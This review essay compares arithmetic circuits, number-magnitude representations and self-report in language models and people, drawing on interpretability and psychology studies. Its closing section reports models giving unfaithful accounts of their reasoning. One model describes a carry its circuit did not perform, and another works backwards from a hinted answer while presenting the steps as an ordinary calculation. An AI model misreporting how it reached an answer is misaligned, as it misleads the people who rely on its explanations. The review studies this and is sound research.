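Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds in this way even when it answers questions about the calendar. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't move six places round a circle, although it represents the months as points on one. The researchers took activity from layer 18 during month questions and patched it into ordinary addition prompts. In more than 60% of cases the model then output the predicted total, or that total plus 100, and it never output a month. For questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the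 patch still often produced the right total, here 30. Many of its calendar errors therefore come from converting the total to a month. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, and the model uses the same ones for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

### Heuristic neurons and clocks

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied neurons in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as results in a certain range, results with a certain remainder (after division by 10, for instance), particular patterns of digits, or two identical inputs. For 36 + 59, one neuron might make all answers between 80 and 100 more likely, and another all answers ending in 5. Together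 they make 85 and 95 the most likely answers, and a few more neurons can narrow the choice to 95.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) tested whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem is written as an equation, a word problem or Python code. They studied three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, and in each format ranked neurons by how much patching them changed the answer. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept only the 50 to 100 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, so the formats share a small core of neurons. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They infer that the failures come from different activity in one circuit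 rather than from separate circuits. However, the successful run had already solved the same problem, so the copied activity may have contained the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where the answer enters the network than about why the failed run went wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, start from how the models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted the activity for a number *a* with the formula

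*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

*C* is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every *T* numbers. A point that circles while it rises traces a helix, so the researchers call the whole code a generalised helix. The repeating parts are called Fourier features, after the mathematical method of breaking a pattern into waves.

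To add two numbers, the proposed Clock algorithm adds their angles. For angles *x* and *y*,

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The number 36 is 6 tenths of a turn around the circle with period 10, and 59 is 9 tenths. Adding them gives 15 tenths, or one full turn plus 5 tenths, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the total is 95 hundredths of a turn. That position alone would be enough to identify 95, but neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10, so a small error would change the answer.

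These accounts are largely compatible. The circle with period 10 carries the information in Claude 3.5 Haiku's units path, while the steadily growing entry and the circle with period 100 carry the information in its rough path. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is active when the position on the period-10 circle is near 5. Feucht and colleagues found direct evidence of this connection, as the 28 neurons they studied fell into clusters that each computed the sum for one period. So, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, heuristic neurons and the Clock algorithm seem to be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

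Researchers still disagree about how well a single formula describes the way models add. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which don't fit neatly on any of the circles. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along its circles, they needed 10 times the normal strength to change the answers reliably. The circles clearly matter, but they may not contain all the information the model uses.

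### Why different models have similar number codes

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these periods in the vectors that models assign to number tokens before any computation. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, as well as in models with quite different designs and in much older word embeddings. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A model can therefore acquire them just by reflecting how often people write each number, so the peaks on their own are not strong evidence that networks converge on one number code.

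The researchers also used a stricter test, which was whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. They trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens and scored the probes with

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, reached 0.85, or about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, stayed at chance, although it had larger peaks than the transformer. When the researchers swapped the numbers between texts, which broke the link between each number and the words around it, the transformer's score fell to 0.29 while its peaks survived. So a usable code requires both suitable data and a suitable architecture, and peaks alone are poor evidence of one.

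Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition written in other bases. In base 15, the models developed codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. The divisors therefore come from the numeral system. People and language models both learn decimal numerals, so if both treat the last digit separately, the shared notation may be enough to explain the similarity.

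### Carrying from left to right

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces 95, the answer to 36 + 59, in one step. Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2 models write one digit per token, starting from the left, so they must account for carries from columns they haven't written yet. Schoolchildren avoid this problem by starting from the right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, the model must account for a carry from the tens column, which depends on a carry from the units.

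Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. Let *t* be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. When adding two numbers, that column may receive a carry of 0 or 1, so the carry it passes on is the whole-number part of either

*t*/10 or (*t* + 1)/10

The tens digits alone determine whether to carry a 1 into the hundreds, unless they add up to 9. In 147 + 293 they add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units digits are. In 147 + 255 they add up to 9, so there is a carry only if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and a model that doesn't use the units digits can't reliably get the hundreds digit right.

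The models did worst on exactly these problems. The researchers tested each kind of carry on 100 problems and measured how often the whole answer was right:

| Kind of problem | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds only | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry that cascades from units to hundreds | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% |
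| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% |

Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the activity just before the models wrote the hundreds digit. The probes identified the coming units digit less than 24% of the time, and the tens digit noticeably more often. Earlier work had found separate groups of neurons in Gemma-2-9B for the hundreds and tens digits but none for the units. The researchers patched the tens group's activity from 347 + 482, which has a carry into the hundreds, into 347 + 231, which doesn't. Across 200 such tests, the probability of a hundreds digit that was one too high rose by 48.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the tens group carries the information about the next column. Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits per token, but in six-digit sums it showed the same weakness at the boundary between tokens, as did a version with 70 billion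 parameters.

The problem gets worse with more numbers because the carry can take more values. With four numbers, it can be as high as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave it uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model looking one column ahead should get the first digit right about 88% of the time with four numbers, compared with 97% with two. As more numbers were added, the models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted, then dropped below the prediction for very long sums.

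A strict one-column limit can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models must have some information about the units. The 97% figure treats every column sum as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9. With random digits, a model that guessed in those cases would be right about 95% of the time, whereas Gemma-2-9B got the first digit right 98.8% of the time. On the two hardest kinds of problem, guessing would average 50%, even if the model always guessed the same way, but Mistral-7B averaged 74%.

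Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that allows for this. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, and propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is safely between 1 and 2. For 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a slight underestimate loses the carry. Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered where Φ was near a whole number and were rare where it was halfway between two. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 reproduced this pattern fairly well. When the researchers steered the model's activity toward a higher or lower carry, a weaker push was enough to change the answer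 if Φ was near a whole number.

The continuous account partly explains the lookahead limit. Each unit in the next column changes Φ by 0.1, which is twice the noise, but each unit in the column after that changes it by only 0.01, which is easily lost in the noise. The two accounts make different predictions about 150 + 240, where the tens add up to 9 and the units to 0. One-column lookahead predicts that the model will guess on both this sum and 147 + 255. If the noise in Qwen3-4B applied to such short sums, the continuous account would predict errors about 2% of the time for 150 + 240 and 34% for 147 + 255.

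Some of the models' errors don't look like slips in the column method. When a model wrongly began the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4, it tended to give 400 instead of 398, even though 6 + 2 is easy to add. In multiplication, language models can reliably predict the first digit of a product but struggle with later ones, according to a finding by Gambardella and colleagues cited by Baeumel and colleagues. For a person multiplying on paper, the last digit is the easiest, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. People's errors in simple multiplication are often answers from elsewhere in the times table, such as 48 for 7 × 8.

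### How people add

Schools teach the column method, but adults doing sums in their heads often use something else. Lemaire and Arnaud (2008), in *Young and Older Adults' Strategies in Complex Arithmetic*, had people describe how they solved two-digit additions and counted nine strategies. Some common ones look like this for 36 + 59:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Columns | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
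| Split into tens and units | 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, then 80 + 15 = 95 |
| Add in jumps | 36 + 50 = 86, then 86 + 9 = 95 |
| Round and correct | 36 + 60 = 96, then 96 − 1 = 95 |

All of these methods rely on memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15. LeFevre and colleagues (1996) found that adults sometimes work out even these sums instead of retrieving the answer, for instance by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. The last three methods can start with the tens, which means many people work from left to right, as Gemma-2 does. Unlike Gemma-2, they can wait to answer until they have added the units, or revise 80 to 95 before they speak.

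When people add in steps, they have to remember intermediate results. Hitch (1978) found that the longer people held part of an answer in memory before writing it down, the more often they got it wrong. Fürst and Hitch (2000) found that a second task that demanded control of attention interfered with adding three-digit numbers, and interfered more when there were more carries. People are also slower and less accurate when the units add up to 10 or more, a finding psychologists call the carry effect.

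People also seem to have separate systems for exact and approximate sums. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues taught Russian–English bilinguals a set of sums in one of their languages. The volunteers were slower to give exact answers in their other language and on sums they hadn't practised, but neither change slowed them much when they only had to choose the closest answer. In brain scans, exact addition relied more on left frontal areas involved in language, and approximate addition on both parietal lobes, which help to represent magnitude. Because the volunteers had practised the exact sums, the training experiment is better evidence about stored facts than about working out a new sum.

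A brain injury can leave someone unable to calculate exactly but still able to tell roughly how big an answer should be. In 1991, Dehaene and Cohen described such a patient, who rejected 2 + 2 = 9 but accepted 2 + 2 = 5.

### Whether the steps match

Like people, Claude 3.5 Haiku can lose the exact answer to a sum but keep its approximate size. When researchers pushed the model's 6+9 features to negative values, its answers spread over a range of about 5. But the exact system in people can produce 95 by itself, while the model's units path produces only the final 5 and needs the rough path to supply the tens.

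Splitting into tens and units is the human method closest to the model's. Both handle the units separately and use a memorised sum for them. A person adding 36 and 59 this way gets 15 from the units and adds its 10 to an exact 80. The model's 6+9 feature passes on an ending of 5, and nothing in the published graph corresponds to the 1 that a person carries. The person also takes the steps one after another and has to remember the 80, while the model runs both paths in the same pass. The graph has no step that subtracts 1, as rounding and correcting would require, although the feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 might suggest that method.

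People combine a rough size with a fact about the last digit when they check an answer. Krueger and Hallford (1984) found that people reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the other way round. Someone could reject 36 + 59 = 96 because the answer should be odd, without working out the sum, and could reject 36 + 59 = 195 because it is far too big. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses much the same kinds of information, but to produce an answer rather than to check one.

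The models that write digit by digit are closer to people in one way, because they represent a carry. In both models and people, the carry also seems to be partly continuous. In *Categorical and Continuous*, Klein and colleagues (2010) scanned people's brains during multi-digit addition. Part of the carry effect depended on whether there was a carry, and involved left-hemisphere language areas and the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to run learned procedures. Another part increased with the sum of the units digits and involved the intraparietal cortex, a region associated with magnitude.

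The continuous parts in models and people probably have different causes, because they predict that different problems will be hard. In two-digit sums, Wen and colleagues' Φ is the sum of the units divided by 10. Among sums with a carry, a noisy threshold would make errors most likely when the units add up to 10, and 6 + 9, where Φ is 1.5, would be one of the safest cases. For people, the demands increase with the sum of the units, so 6 + 9 should be harder than 6 + 4. Researchers could test this by giving people and a digit-by-digit model the same sums and comparing how people's response times and the model's error rates change as the sum of the units increases.

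## Sense of magnitude in models and in people

People can tell that 83 is larger than 47 without subtracting, and that one crowd is larger than another without counting. Psychologists attribute this to the approximate number system, an evolutionarily old system for estimating quantities, which they distinguish from the learned symbols and rules of exact calculation. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) summarises Stanislas Dehaene's influential triple-code model of how the two connect. According to the model, people represent a number in three formats, each with its own neural basis: a written numeral (7), a word ("seven") and an amount on a mental number line. They convert between the formats as a task requires, and use the number line to compare sizes.

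### How people compare numbers

Much of the evidence for the number line comes from response times. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer, in which Stanford students picked the larger of two digits as quickly as they could. Psychologists have since established three effects:

- Distance effect: people respond faster when the numbers are further apart, so 1 against 9 is faster than 1 against 2.
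- Size effect: at a fixed distance, people respond faster to smaller numbers, so 1 against 2 is faster than 8 against 9.
- Ratio effect: people respond faster as the larger number becomes a bigger multiple of the smaller.

Weber's law, which psychologists first applied to the senses, describes the same pattern:

Δ*S* / *S* = *k*

*S* is the size of a stimulus, Δ*S* is the smallest difference a person can reliably notice, and *k* is a constant called the Weber fraction. For people judging numbers, *k* is about 0.10 to 0.25, according to Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. A logarithmic number line would explain the law. If the position of *n* is log(*n*), then

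distance between *a* and *b* = log(*b*) − log(*a*) = log(*b*/*a*)

so the distance depends only on the ratio.

| Pair | Distance on an even line | Distance on a logarithmic line | Smallest noticeable difference from the first number if *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 110 and 120 | 10 | 0.09 | 22 |

On the logarithmic line, 10 and 20 are eight times as far apart as 110 and 120. Someone estimating at a glance could tell 10 dots from 20 but not 110 from 120. With written numerals, people get both pairs right, and the main difference is that they take longer to compare 110 and 120.

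Response times can't prove that the mental number line is logarithmic. If people spaced numbers evenly but their impression of each number was imprecise in proportion to its size, 110 and 120 would still be hard to tell apart. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which young children and people with little formal education placed numbers logarithmically. Education makes the spacing more even, but the compression persists in estimation and for large numbers.

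### How models compare numbers

With models, researchers measure accuracy or confidence instead of response time, but these measures don't work well for simple comparisons. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3's confidence about which of two numbers was larger was so high that no distance effect could appear.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance, the number of digits one must change, add or delete to turn one numeral into the other, explained 21%. Together they explained 73%, but only 57% when the researchers replaced logarithmic distance with linear distance.

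The models therefore treat a numeral partly as an amount and partly as a string of digits, which can lead to mistakes. Marjieh and colleagues had models choose which of two concentrations was closer to a target, such as 231 or 357 when the target was 331. The right answer is 357, but 231 differs from the target by only one digit, and this kind of similarity led models to answer incorrectly.

Cacioli made comparison harder by mixing formats, as in "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 75% of the time when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller, and 89% when it was 3 times the smaller. Cacioli estimated the model's Weber fraction at 0.20, which is within the human range, but with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.36. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 needs a 20% difference to be right three times out of four. If they judge size on a noisy logarithmic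 scale, they should be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama's accuracy changed far less, so many of its errors probably came from something other than an imprecise sense of size, such as misreading the expressions.

Mistral-7B-Instruct had a Weber fraction of 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. It scored only 50% on plain numerals, so Cacioli suggests that the model can't use its number line to answer. But Mistral was nearly perfect on numerals in another experiment in the same paper, so the wording of the prompt may explain the low score.

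### Number lines inside models

Researchers can also measure the spacing of numbers inside a model directly. AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six models prompts such as "5=5, 102=102, 990=990, 12=" and recorded the activity at the last equals sign. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activity varies most without using the numbers' values. The numbers came from groups around successive powers of ten, and the researchers fitted the gaps between the groups' average positions with

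gap after group *i* ≈ α × β^*i*

β is 10 on an even line, where each gap is ten times the last, and 1 on a logarithmic line, where the gaps are equal. A repeat of the analysis used partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction most closely related to the numbers' values.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
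| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing between numbers is close to logarithmic or more compressed, though the numbers are poorly ordered in Llama-3.1-8B. With PLS, the compression is weaker in every model and disappears in Mistral-7B, where the estimate is very uncertain.

Another problem is that each group's numbers have about one more digit than the previous group's, so a model that represented only the number of digits would also have a β near 1. To check for this, AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, the strings also formed an ordered, compressed line, but it accounted for only about half as much of the variation in activity as the number line did. In GPT-2 Large, the strings had almost no order. Length may therefore explain much of the result in some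 models but not in others.

AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli both contrast the compressed line with the result in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B as the models read addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and more flexible probes did no better. However, the probes predicted log₂(*x*) rather than *x*. "Linearly" in the title means that a weighted sum of activations can recover the value, not that the models space numbers evenly. On the direction the probes found, 10 and 20 would be as far apart as 100 and 200, as on a logarithmic line.

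The two findings hardly conflict. Neither trained method is a good guide to how models space numbers, because each tends to find the spacing it was trained on. PLS was trained on the raw values and came closer to an even line, while Zhu and colleagues used logarithms.

Cacioli tries to reconcile the findings and avoids this problem by measuring the distances between a model's vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the later layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with distances on a logarithmic line, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for an evenly spaced line. The logarithmic line also fitted better in Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B. Logarithmic size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distance, and digit count for 8–15%. This is the best evidence of compression, although the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves of similar shape.

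A compressed line is also only part of how models represent numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered exact integers from number embeddings with very high accuracy. It also found wave-like patterns in most of the models, consistent with the circular codes that models use for addition.

### The same numbers in different tasks

Hu and colleagues examined whether the arrangement of the numbers 1 to 9 changes with the task. They put the numbers into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, and odd or prime numbers, and recorded activity in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math. They used the similarity of two numbers' vectors in place of response time. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) had used the same approach to find all three human effects in several models.

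The distance and ratio effects appeared in almost every task. The size effect was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared in sentences about a larger number or the next number, but not in sentences about a smaller number or the previous one.

To compare two tasks, the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's arrangement of numbers to fit the other's. The average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. Yet in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation in one task usually explained less than a fifth of the variation in another. The model seems to keep the relations between numbers across tasks but represent the numbers in different parts of its activity space. The direction separating odd from even numbers was almost at right angles (88.8°) to the direction for size, so the model can represent both properties with little interference.

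Numerals and number words also occupied separate regions with similar arrangements. This resembles the triple-code model's separate formats for numerals and words, but in people both formats connect to one code for magnitude. Hu and colleagues did not intervene on the language models, so their results can't show whether the two arrangements connect to a common code or are separate copies.

### Jumps at 10 and 100

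On a logarithmic line, the gap between 9 and 10 is slightly smaller than the one between 8 and 9. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli found that it was larger in six models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, at 1.4 to 2.3 times the average gap between other neighbouring numbers. At 15, a control point, the ratio was close to 1.

Cacioli then added a fixed extra distance between numbers with different digit counts. This improved the logarithmic line's correlation with the models' geometry by 0.02 to 0.09 around 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 around 100, but by at most 0.04 around 150. The jump in distance between digit counts also affected the models' output slightly. Four of the models almost always picked the larger number, and all four were more confident when the two numbers had different digit counts than when they had the same digit count and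 were equally far apart on a logarithmic scale.

Most of the models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, but Llama-3 uses a single token for each and still shows the jump. Cacioli concludes that the change in written characters is enough to produce it. Llama-3 doesn't receive the characters inside a token, though, so it must have learned the difference from how texts use these numbers.

People's sense of magnitude has boundaries too, though not necessarily the same ones as models'. Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu found in 1981 that response times jump at decade boundaries when people compare two-digit numbers. Between 49 and 50, for example, the tens digit changes but the number of digits doesn't. Researchers could test models at 199 and 200, where every digit changes but the number of digits stays the same.

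### Whether models use the number line

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the direction their probes had found affects addition in Mistral-7B. Pushing activity in layers 14 to 19 towards larger numbers increased the answer in up to 73% of cases. The effect was crude, and in one example the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. Changing a single digit's activity was much more precise. When they replaced the activity for the 6 in 5678 with activity from a 9, the answer rose by exactly 300. A direction for size can therefore influence a sum, but the model also relies on the separate digits.

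The causal evidence for comparison is weaker. When Cacioli pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activity along a direction for magnitude at layer 5, the probability of an answer changed by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the geometry was most clearly logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The digit-count direction also had a much larger effect on confidence at layer 5 than at layer 16.

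So the clearest number line may not be the one the model uses to compare numbers. Or the intervention may have come too late. In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that patching the number tokens mattered mainly before layer 14, and patching the last token mattered after layer 20. If Llama works similarly, it has already moved the information from the number tokens to the last token by layer 23. Cacioli also fitted the direction to only 26 numbers in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted equally well.

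### Where the compression comes from

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted six million integers in a web corpus and found that frequency falls roughly as *n*^−0.77. Efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, explains how this could produce compression. A system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely than rare ones. In the simplest version, it gives each value space in proportion to its frequency, so a number's position is the running total of the frequencies below it:

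position of *n* ∝ ∫ *x*^−*a* d*x*

If *a* is 1, the result is log(*n*), which puts 10 and 20 about eight times as far apart as 110 and 120. Cacioli considers 0.77 close enough to 1, but in this simple version of the theory, 0.77 gives *n*^0.23, which would make the first gap only about five times the second. Cacioli's measurements of the models were almost exactly logarithmic, so they show more compression than this version predicts.

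Word frequency alone doesn't explain the gradient either. Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency, and the nouns were arranged by meaning, with no comparable gradient. Digit strings clearly contribute. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 4, the share of Llama-3.1-70B's ratings explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%, while the share explained by logarithmic distance fell from 78% to 34%. An amount is the same in any base, so ratings based purely on magnitude would not have changed.

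A direct test of the frequency explanation would compare models trained on text with different number frequencies. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues designed such a study, with nine base models and four training corpora, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*. Since corpora differ in many other ways, even a close match between number frequencies and the models' sense of magnitude would only be a correlation. Researchers could learn more by training the same model on copies of one corpus that differ only in their numbers.

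Human number sense can't have come from text. Infants have a rough sense of magnitude before they know any numerals, and Nieder and Miller (2003) found compressed coding of quantity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Cacioli cites work in rodents that traces Weber's law to the accumulation of noisy signals over time, a process that transformers lack. How often different numbers appear in text may partly reflect the number sense of the people who wrote it, so models may have acquired the compression from people.

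A compressed line is therefore weak evidence of a shared number sense. Better evidence would be a magnitude code that stays the same when the wording changes, as the triple-code model proposes for people. Cacioli instead found that models represented equal durations or distances in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", less similarly than different amounts in the same unit. Llama and Mistral also did no better than chance when comparing amounts in mixed units, although they may simply have failed to convert the units.

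## What models and people can report about their own processing

After Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 95 as the answer to 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 9. The circuit that produced the answer had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's explanation of its addition incomplete rather than false, because it leaves out the features that work like entries in an addition table. That seems too generous, because the explanation also includes a carry that the circuit apparently didn't perform.

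Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add through whatever parameter changes improved its predictions, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, so the explanation need not match the circuit. This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers traced the features behind the answer "95" but not those behind the explanation "carried the 1". The graph is therefore evidence that the explanation was wrong, but it doesn't show where the explanation came from.

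Models can also write a false account before they answer. Barez and colleagues describe another case from the same study, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers warn that such tests can overstate the problem.

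### False explanations in people

Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation a confabulation. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain their judgements using general beliefs about how such judgements are made. In one of their studies, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

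Smith and Miller objected a year later that the evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across a group, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. If position swayed 30 out of 100 shoppers (invented numbers), the other 70 would be right to deny that it affected them, and the data wouldn't show which 30 were swayed.

In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then on some trials secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The wording of these explanations differed little from that of explanations for real choices. Still, people's reports depend partly on their internal evidence. In a 2021 study, Rebouillat and colleagues found that misleading feedback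 influenced participants' reports more when their internal evidence for the decision was weak.

Children can solve an arithmetic problem one way and report the method taught in school, which is a closer parallel to Claude 3.5 Haiku's false report of carrying. Siegler and Stern (1998) gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation because the 5s cancel. Most of the children started answering too quickly to have calculated, but still said that they had added and subtracted. They reported the shortcut only later.

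### When people's reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports by arguing that people can often report what they attended to during a task, though they may have to infer why they did something. Someone who adds 36 and 59 aloud might say "fifteen, carry one, nine, ninety-five" without any theory of how they add. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for an explanation afterwards, which is a less reliable kind of report in people too.

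The contrast with the model also depends on whether adults who say they carried actually did. The carry effect and the interference from a second task suggest that many adults do carry. Reports about simple sums are less reliable. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that adults' accounts of whether they remembered or worked out an answer shifted with the instructions. But Grabner and De Smedt (2011) found that electrical activity in the brain differed between answers people said they had remembered and answers they said they had worked out, so the reports are somewhat informative. This evidence doesn't provide an error rate for reports about sums like 36 + 59. Adults who report a carry are probably right more often than not, but some may have started from the tens and described the school method out of habit.

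### Planting a concept in the model

One false explanation doesn't prove that models have no access to their own activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes.
- That dependence must run through the model's internal activity, not through text it has already written.
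- The model must register the state as a state of its own, rather than just being pushed to say a word.

The false carry fails the first condition. To test the others, Lindsey injected concepts into several Claude models. For the concept "all caps", he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity on text in capitals, subtracted its activity on a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said it did, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it must have used its internal activity.

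Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. He also couldn't check the details the models added, such as a description of the thought as overly intense.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it. The model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model described the word as intended. It had evidently compared the word with its own earlier activity. Many of Johansson's participants failed to notice a similar swap, but two attractive faces are much easier to confuse than a sensible reply and "bread".

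### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model might describe itself correctly because it knows how similar models behave. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test to rule out this explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost" (an invented example).

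 They measured each model's preference directly, as

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

and also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

One study compared language models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. Models did well on both measures, but the two agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on word prediction, also found no such advantage. Linguists routinely ask people whether a sentence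 sounds right and treat the answer as evidence of the speaker's grammar. These results suggest that asking a model the same question is a poor guide to the knowledge it uses when it produces sentences.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether training could help models report on their own processing. They fine-tuned several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, using descriptions from other interpretability tools as the correct answers. They then measured how closely a model's description of a new feature matched the reference description, and how well its description of a whole activity vector predicted similar activity on other text.

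| Model giving the description | New features | Whole activity vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
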